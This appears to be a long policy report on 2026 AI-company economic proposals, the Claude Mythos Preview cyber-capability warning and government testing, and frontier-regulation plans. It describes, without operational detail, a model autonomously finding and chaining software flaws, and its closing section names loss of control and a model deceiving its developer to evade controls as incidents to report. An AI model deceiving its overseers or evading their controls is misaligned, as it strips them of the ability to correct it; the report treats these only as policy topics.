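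The grants went to 14 projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That is an average of about $71,000 in cash each. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027, and several of them cover details that the April paper left out:

- The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the liberal Urban Institute will run a commission that links measurable signs of disruption to policy responses.
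- The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that belong to the person instead of the job. It will also build a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which pays out when a whole occupation changes.
- The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy in which labour earns a smaller share.

Chalfant (2026) points out in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the recipients come from across the political spectrum. One recipient, the Tax Foundation, usually argues against heavier taxes on investment, so OpenAI was at least willing to fund a group that may dislike its tax ideas.

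### Critics of the OpenAI paper

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, called OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy in the form of policy proposals. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, cites OpenAI's idea for helping workers start businesses by letting AI handle the overheads. That idea gives no role to state or federal government, so it reads more like a product pitch. The "Right to AI" would have governments help pay for access to tools that OpenAI sells. The wealth fund would in effect put every citizen into an AI mutual fund, and social programmes would then depend on the industry doing well.

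Salvaggio also compares the paper with OpenAI's lobbying. The company now proposes audits and incident reporting, but in 2024 it urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that included both. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a state making these rules, or to the details of the bill. This is fair, since a company can support audits and still think a particular audit law is bad. But the comparison shows why officials should look at how a company responds to actual bills as well as what it publishes.

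Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, was harsher. In a post quoted by Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Leicht wrote that such large changes to society won't happen by themselves, and that the paper was therefore "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". On this view, talk of a new social contract lets a company look responsible while resisting the more modest rules that legislators might pass. Leicht thought the industry should instead put its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda.

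Other readers were more positive. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, credited OpenAI for putting the ideas on paper, but had heard all of them in the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024 and saw few mechanisms for carrying them out. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, found the paper less vague than the company's earlier documents. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, said OpenAI had the largest stake in the debate, but agreed that governments are behind and thought the paper should be taken seriously. Gardels thought OpenAI was filling a gap left by unimaginative politicians.

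The August grants are the closest OpenAI has come to an answer. The company wrote in its announcement that technology companies shouldn't make these choices alone, and that independent groups should challenge assumptions, "including ours". Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, told Chalfant that democracies need to decide how to deploy AI. The grants partly address Feliz's point, because they pay people to work out mechanisms. They do little to address Leicht's complaint about where the industry spends its political money, because giving think tanks a million dollars doesn't show that OpenAI will lobby for a capital gains tax.

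### From nine ideas to a framework

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published in October 2025, sorts nine economic ideas by how badly AI might disrupt the economy. Most came from outside researchers, and the company stressed that they weren't necessarily its own positions. American Compass, a conservative think tank, proposed paying employers $10,000 a year to take on trainees. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a programme for workers displaced by automation that could start at around $700 million a year.

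The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggested studying taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for. Anthropic wrote that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would directly reduce its revenue and profits.

The October list was fairly close to what Pielke calls honest brokering, since it set out many options and named the people behind them. In June Anthropic (2026) chose among those options. It recommended immediate training grants and tax incentives for keeping workers. The October list had included token taxes as an idea for a moderate scenario, with measurable job losses and falling wages, but the June framework mentions levies on AI use only for its most severe scenario. The framework also omits a proposal to close corporate tax loopholes, which the October list described as useful in nearly any scenario. Anthropic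 may have had good economic reasons for these changes, but it doesn't explain them in the framework, and the changes put off the taxes that an AI company would be most likely to pay.

Some of the June proposals apply whatever happens to employment. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies, and it wants AI labs, including itself, to report how customers deploy their models and how this affects workforces. This would help with the main weakness of Anthropic's Economic Index, which is that it covers only one company's users. A small government unit would interpret the data and warn officials early. States would also replace the old computer systems that run unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many of these systems were overwhelmed, took months to deliver emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

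The rest of the framework has three tiers. The first describes an economy with about 5% unemployment, the second one with about 10%, and the third one with unemployment above "historical peaks".

### Tier 1: about 5% unemployment

At 5% unemployment, the economy looks normal, but workers may be losing the value of their skills faster than they can learn new ones. Anthropic's main proposal for this tier is to expand the investment accounts that the federal government has begun opening for children at birth. Young adults and workers in exposed occupations would get accounts next, followed eventually by all working-age adults. People could spend the money on retraining or on moving to another city for a job.

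The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to let them hold shares in AI companies too. Salvaggio's objection to OpenAI's wealth fund also applies here, because millions of account holders would have a reason to want AI companies to do well.

These accounts grow slowly. A $1,000 deposit earning 6% a year is worth about $1,800 after ten years, which wouldn't replace many weeks of lost pay. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts won't cushion anyone in the near term, and gives their slow growth as a reason to start early.

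Wage insurance would help sooner. Suppose an insurance clerk loses a $60,000 job and can find only one that pays $45,000. If the government covered half the difference, she would get $7,500 a year for a limited time, and she might take the new job instead of waiting for one like her last. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance got more people into work and paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax, but it also cites less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany. Wage insurance can help only if there are lower-paid jobs to take, so the American result may not hold in an economy where AI is reducing demand for most kinds of work.

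In the studies Anthropic cites, traditional government retraining programmes have an uneven record, but shorter courses that train people for particular employers and sectors have raised participants' incomes significantly. Anthropic therefore favours grants for these shorter courses. They prepare people for jobs that employers are trying to fill, though employers' needs could change before trainees finish if AI keeps improving quickly. Online systems that match people to jobs have had only modest effects.

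Anthropic also proposes tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI, but warns that these credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. The company deserves praise for including evidence against its own recommendations. A legislator discussing wage insurance with a sceptical economist would already know the likely objections.

### Tier 2: about 10% unemployment

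If unemployment reaches 10%, Anthropic's priority is longer unemployment insurance. Since 1970, a US programme has extended benefits when a state's unemployment is high. But these extensions can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work, which is the usual objection to them. It also cites work showing that household spending drops sharply when benefits run out. But economists have argued for decades about how much longer benefits discourage job searches, and Anthropic cites only studies that found a small effect. Both downturns were also temporary, so workers could reasonably wait for hiring to recover. Someone whose occupation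 is disappearing might spend the extra months looking for a job that no longer exists.

People who had used up their benefits, and new graduates who couldn't find a first job, could get monthly payments for basic needs. Those who took jobs in understaffed fields such as childcare and nursing would get more. Workers in the hardest-hit industries could also get retraining and help with moving. Career counselling and help with job searches have modestly raised earnings.

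The framework's most striking commitment is that Anthropic would support government regulations and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms if disruption at this level outpaces the economy's ability to adapt. Anthropic insists that the rules apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Such rules could cost Anthropic a lot of sales, since it makes money when companies hand work over to Claude. But the commitment is vague. It appears in the framework's introduction and has no entry of its own among the Tier 2 measures, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it means a tax on layoffs, a limit on automation in some industries or something else.

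### Tier 3: unemployment above historical peaks

In Tier 3, unemployment is higher than the country has ever sustained, while AI drives output to record levels. Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance further and gradually move everyone towards the same basic payment. It argues that after people have been out of work for several years, it becomes hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier. Anthropic would also spend public money on jobs in care, education and other work that people may still want humans to do.

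Income support on this scale would need new revenue. Anthropic lists options but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario." The money could come from higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, or levies on AI use. Government could distribute it through a universal basic income, a sovereign wealth fund, or shares for workers in AI companies.

Amodei goes a little further than the framework. In a passage quoted by Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he writes that if AI greatly and permanently reduces the demand for labour, much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for it.

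### Which tier was the United States in at the end of 2026?

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That puts the country in Tier 1 of Anthropic's framework, in which the government would expand investment accounts, offer wage insurance and fund training, but not yet lengthen unemployment benefits or slow the displacement of workers.

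Other figures for the same period look worse. Hiring had stalled, and employers cut slightly more jobs than they added. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may not be the main reason, because workers' share was falling long before ChatGPT. But both companies' plans are meant to address income moving from workers to owners, and Anthropic's main trigger doesn't measure this shift.

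The unemployment rate also misses many of the young people who seem to be affected first, because graduates who go back to university or settle for bar work don't count as unemployed. Anthropic tells governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income as well, but it sets no thresholds for any of them. An official can't tell from the framework whether the third-quarter labour share of 49.6% is a reason to move to Tier 2, or whether 45% would be. That figure would have crossed a threshold set at half of national income.

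Unemployment could also reach the trigger for reasons unrelated to AI. It reached 10% in 2009 because of a financial crisis. Longer benefits helped people then and would help them again, but slowing the spread of AI would do nothing about a banking collapse. The unemployment rate also can't show whether lost jobs will come back, which matters because Anthropic wants temporary support if the shock is temporary and permanent changes if it isn't. The proposed government unit would have to make these judgements, so it might matter more than the 5% and 10% figures.

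It's also unclear where Tier 3 begins, because Anthropic doesn't say which "historical peak" it means. US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, 10.8% in late 1982 and just under 15% in April 2020. If Anthropic means the 1982 peak, Tier 3 begins less than a percentage point above Tier 2, but if it means the 1933 peak, Tier 3 begins only after about 24 million more people have lost their jobs, in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

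Anthropic describes Tier 3 as unemployment "at levels never before sustained", which seems to mean higher than in the Depression, since the 2020 spike was brief. On that reading, a country with 20% unemployment would still be in Tier 2, and Anthropic would not yet recommend a new tax on AI.

### Costs and who would pay

Anthropic's plan is more specific about when to act. It sets numerical levels for its main trigger, matches measures to each level, and cites evidence for most of those measures. OpenAI's plan has a better mechanism for acting quickly, because its whole package of emergency support would start automatically, but OpenAI hasn't chosen the thresholds. A legislator could usefully combine the two by writing Anthropic's levels into OpenAI's automatic system and adding levels for wages and labour's share of income.

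Neither company estimates the total cost of its plan, though some measures would clearly be expensive. Putting $1,000 into an account for each of about 200 million working-age adults would cost about $200 billion. An extra 13 weeks of unemployment benefits at $400 a week would cost $26 billion if five million people drew them.

Taxpayers would presumably cover most of this at first. Anthropic says government would fund wage insurance, and it names possible new taxes only for Tier 3, but the company says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. Alongside the framework, it announced a $200 million fund for large trials and evaluations of public policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme.

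The research fund is 20 times the $10 million that Anthropic had committed to its economics programme in October 2025, and 200 times the cash in OpenAI's grants. It could be very useful. A good trial of wage insurance, for example, might show why the American results were better than the Canadian and German ones. But the fund will pay for studying policies, and governments would still have to pay to run them nationwide.

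OpenAI's tax proposals are bolder than Anthropic's, though they might not cost OpenAI much soon. It suggests raising taxes on capital gains and corporate income without waiting for mass unemployment. A higher capital gains tax would fall on Altman's fellow investors and on OpenAI's shareholders when they sell. OpenAI would owe nothing under a tax on "sustained AI-driven returns" until it had such returns, and many AI firms still lose money. Altman's 2.5% levy would cost OpenAI billions of dollars in shares whether or not it made a profit, but the company left that figure out of its paper. Some of its other ideas, such as public support for access to AI and a faster expansion of the electricity grid, would probably bring it business.

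Anthropic's Tier 1 proposals would cost it little beyond the work of reporting its data. Slowing job displacement, which it would support only if unemployment more than doubled from its November level, could cost it far more. So could a levy on tokens, which depends on even worse conditions. Anthropic has offered more of its own money now, while OpenAI has suggested taxing those who gain most from AI earlier than Anthropic would. Neither company has yet backed a specific tax bill that would cost it a substantial amount.

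### Uptake in Washington

Public ownership is the idea that has spread furthest. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, quotes him telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Stan reported the next day that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans this equity.

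Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive independent from Vermont, published a bill on 18 June that would create a sovereign wealth fund. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares into it. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund and could use the fund's shareholder votes to oppose company decisions that might cause widespread job losses. Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". His bill goes well beyond OpenAI's proposal, which would give citizens returns from a fund but wouldn't give the public control over AI firms.

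Sanders estimated that the fund would at first pay each person about $1,000 a year. For a population of about 340 million, that would cost some $340 billion a year. The bill allows the government to spend 5% of the fund's value annually, so the fund would have to be worth $6.8 trillion. The AI businesses it half-owned would together have to be worth twice that, or about 16 times as much as OpenAI. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, but Roll Call reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms aren't profitable.

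The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The non-partisan Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). It also noted that, as of July, nobody had published details of Trump's talks with the companies.

It's hard to say how much the company plans contributed to this. Altman met Sanders around the time of the bill, and OpenAI's paper had been out for two months by then. Anthropic's framework came out after both Trump and Sanders had spoken in favour of public stakes, so it can't have started the discussion, although Anthropic's October list had included sovereign wealth funds.

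In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may welcome a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of OpenAI and sent voters a yearly cheque from that stake would find it harder to let the company fail or to pass a law that cut its share price. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund to bail out AI companies, but a later Congress could still bail them out with other money.

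The less dramatic proposals have had less attention. The White House's March 2026 AI framework includes training for workers, as Angelo notes, but it came out before either company's plan. Wage insurance and automatic extensions of unemployment benefits would need Congress to spend money on a problem that doesn't yet show up in the unemployment rate.

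## Claude Mythos Preview: warning governments of a new cyber capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at breaking into software that the company didn't plan to release it to the public. Anthropic had already told US officials about the model. It also gave some of the organisations that maintain the world's most important software early access, so they could use the model to repair their own code. This warning was about something a model could already do, whereas the economic plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published that year deal mostly with job losses that may never come. Less than two months after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI.

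### What Anthropic found

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a vulnerability (a mistake in the software) and then develop an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it). According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was much better at both than earlier models. Anthropic reported that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks of use, nearly all of them without human steering.

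Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of a machine.

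Developers had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once a fix is out and Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what the company had in April.

Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so it expected other developers' models to catch up soon. Some of those developers might be less careful. Anthropic restricted access because it didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first.

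### Who heard first

Anthropic says it briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities before any external release (heise, *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*). A company official told Axios that the briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026).

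About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two security firms about AI and cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to a meeting at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. The Bank of Canada met with Canadian banks that Friday.

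Because the briefings were private, it's hard to tell what evidence officials saw. It's also unclear who decided to hold the model back. Anthropic presented the decision as its own, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out". Both accounts could be partly true.

The warning also came from a company that part of the government was trying to cut off. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos anyway. CISA, which power companies and banks look to for advice on threats, had no access two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA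 lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff.

However good Anthropic's briefing was, CISA could do little with it for weeks. The agency eventually got full access, but Defense One (2026) reported in June that the White House still hadn't set clear parameters for using it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders first access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and access also went to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose software is widely used but often has few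 paid maintainers.

By early June, Anthropic said the model had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, and the company was extending access to 150 more organisations, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

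Wider access lets more defenders use the model but makes it harder to contain. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that the administration asked Anthropic to pause the expansion, and that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos through an outside vendor. In October Anthropic replaced the single programme with three tiers of access, and security professionals can now apply for the tier that suits their work.

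### How government testing works

A government that receives such a warning needs a way to check it. In the United States, this is CAISI's job. In 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are memoranda of understanding, which aren't legally binding, as Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Besides testing the models, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

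The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 also allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that evaluators from across government can take part. Classified testing matters for cyber work because much of the government's knowledge of real attacks is secret, but secrecy makes the programme harder for outsiders to follow. The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the agreements from its website within a week of the signing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), though NIST has a version on its site.

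Britain's arrangement is also voluntary. A minister told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI gets access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. When it began testing, the institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) said it would keep its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and would publish some results but withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. techUK (2024), a trade association, told its members that the institute doesn't intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

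Neither body can block a release. If testers think a model is too dangerous, they can tell the company, warn ministers or other officials, and perhaps publish some of their findings. The company can still release the model unless another part of government has the power to stop it.

### What the British tests found

The most detailed government results on Mythos come from Britain's AI Security Institute, though CAISI was reportedly testing the model too. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

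These challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also built simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site.

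In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Because each version had only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck.

The newer version seems to be the one that Glasswing partners had been using since April. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to partners. If the institute's first results came from the early version, its April report understated the capabilities of the model already in use. Access before release is less useful if the company later releases a stronger version.

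The tests support a good part of Anthropic's account. They show that Mythos could carry out long attacks by itself and did better than earlier models. They don't show that it could defeat a well-run security team, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The published tests also didn't cover Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. The best evidence for that claim is the flaws, since developers can confirm them.

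### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Much of the order is about defence. Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA had to make security tools, including advanced models where appropriate, easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Glasswing's launch partners didn't include organisations of these kinds. The order also makes it a priority for the Justice Department to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

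The rest is about new models. Agencies had 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyber ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports generally described this as a review before public release. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos, the government could have had the model up to a month before Apple or Microsoft did.

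The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. It also doesn't set out what happens if the NSA finds that a model is dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Bloomberg that a normal vulnerability report gives the vendor something to fix, but it isn't obvious what the government would do with a model it gets 30 days early. Officials could usefully scan their own networks in that time, but 30 days isn't long for an agency to repair what it finds. Because the tests are classified, outsiders also won't be able to judge whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold.

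### Did the warning lead to the order?

On 6 May, Hassett said the White House was studying an order requiring future models that create vulnerabilities to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Vance, who had championed deregulation, reportedly grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. The order's system of trusted partners looks a lot like Glasswing.

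But the administration had started before April. One source told Axios that a security framework for AI used by government was in the works before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026), and Bloomberg reported in Insurance Journal that Mythos accelerated existing efforts. Much of the design was older, since President Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, had required developers to submit their safety test results, and CAISI had been arranging voluntary access since 2024. The New York Times reported that the White House plan followed Britain's approach, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

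Officials were reacting to more than Claude Mythos Preview. By early May OpenAI also had a model with strong cyber abilities, GPT-5.5. Public hostility to AI was growing too, including among Republicans.

The order's opponents shaped its final terms more than Anthropic did. An earlier draft would have let companies submit models up to 90 days before release, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). Trump was due to sign on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, had all spoken to him since the previous night. Musk denied influencing the decision and wrote that Trump had spoken to him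 only after declining to sign. The version Trump signed in June cut the maximum from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases.

The warning probably explains why the order came in mid-2026 and why it is mostly about cybersecurity. Without the warning, the administration might well have issued something similar later, after GPT-5.5 or a serious attack. There is much less evidence that Anthropic shaped the order's details, and its own proposal for a testing law, published the same month, goes considerably further than the order.

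The government also used compulsion despite the voluntary order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration issued a directive requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version that the company had released widely. Anthropic said it had disabled both models for all customers, according to SecurityWeek. Fortune (2026) reported that company executives then negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. What happens when officials object therefore seems to depend less on the testing agreements than on what other powers the administration is willing to use.

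### The warning as an advertisement

Anthropic's warning that Mythos could outperform almost every human hacker also advertised the model's coding ability to customers. Glasswing's partners first used Mythos with free credits, after which Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The model also improved the company's position in Washington. Within ten days of the announcement, the White House was discussing how to use Mythos across the government, even though the Pentagon was still trying to blacklist the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By late June Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

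The announcement also contained some advocacy. Anthropic described the new capabilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a position it already held. Because the company chose who could use the model, sceptics without access had to rely on Anthropic, its partners or government testers.

One reply is that holding back its best model was an expensive way for Anthropic to advertise it. The company gave up sales to the general public, and it could have attracted plenty of attention by releasing Mythos with impressive scores. The June directive also shows that alarming officials about your own products can backfire. But Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, since a company can believe its warning and also benefit from the publicity.

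Anthropic's claim of a leap is well supported for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found that the version of Mythos that partners had was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly anywhere from three to 13). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests and didn't cause a catastrophe when it launched. Epoch found that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos, and that others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

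The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

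The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one more flaw, a minor one, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. But curl is an unusually hard case. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

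Testing could settle more of this. A government institute could give Mythos and several older models the same code and the same budget, and count the real flaws each one finds. It could also repeat its attack simulations with defenders on the network, which the AI Security Institute says it plans to do. Testing can't show why Anthropic spoke up, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that judging this was not part of the institute's task, which was to find out whether Mythos was a real step change. A capability test also can't show whether 50 organisations was the right number to trust with the model, because that depends on how quickly they could fix their software and how soon attackers would have something as good.

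## Company proposals for regulating the most capable models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left AI model testing voluntary. The same day, OpenAI published a plan for compulsory federal testing, and Anthropic and Google published their own plans by the end of the month. In August, Meta publicly opposed government review before release. The four companies disagree mostly about who should examine a new model, when, and whether anyone should be able to stop its release.

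Anthropic's plan, the Advanced AI Framework, is the most detailed of these and the only one that describes how the government could block a model. According to Axios, it goes far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

### Which developers Anthropic's rules would cover

Anthropic (2026) proposes rules that would apply only to developers that meet two conditions. The developer must build models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

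| Invented developer | Operations to train its model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 5 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $1.6 billion | Yes, because of its spending |
| Small biology company | 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | $90 million | No |

Even if the biology company's model could guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a virus more contagious, the company would have no duty to test the model or report on it, and the regulator would have no power over its release.

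The computing test does not exempt the company. Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of their top speed, would need roughly seven million chip-hours to do 10²⁵ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, less than 2% of the amount a company would have to spend to meet the spending test.

Anthropic thinks the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It suggests that a test based on what models can do might later make more sense than one based on training, and it wants a government agency to review the criteria every year. But a capability test would still miss the biology company unless the agency also changed the financial tests. There is a decent case for exempting small firms today, because new dangerous abilities have tended to appear first at the biggest labs, but that case gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

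### Four risks and two kinds of report

The framework covers catastrophic risk as defined by California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic lists four sources of this risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. It includes the last because AI that does research could speed up any of the other three.

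OpenAI and Google also list chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none of the three companies' frontier rules deals with fraud, discrimination or lost jobs. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's plan line by line and calls this narrow focus both defensible and convenient. Catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but most of the rules that cost a product business money are about everyday harms.

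Every six months, a developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. The report would describe what the models can do in each of the four areas, how someone might use those abilities to cause harm, what the developer has done about it, and how much risk remains. Anthropic adds that someone reading only the public version should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

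Between these reports, developers would publish a system card whenever they put a materially more capable or less protected model on general release. This requirement wouldn't have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations, so the public could have waited up to six months to read about it in a risk report.

Developers would also have 15 days to tell the agency about a critical safety incident. Anthropic means one of four things by this:

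- Someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or maliciously alters them.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

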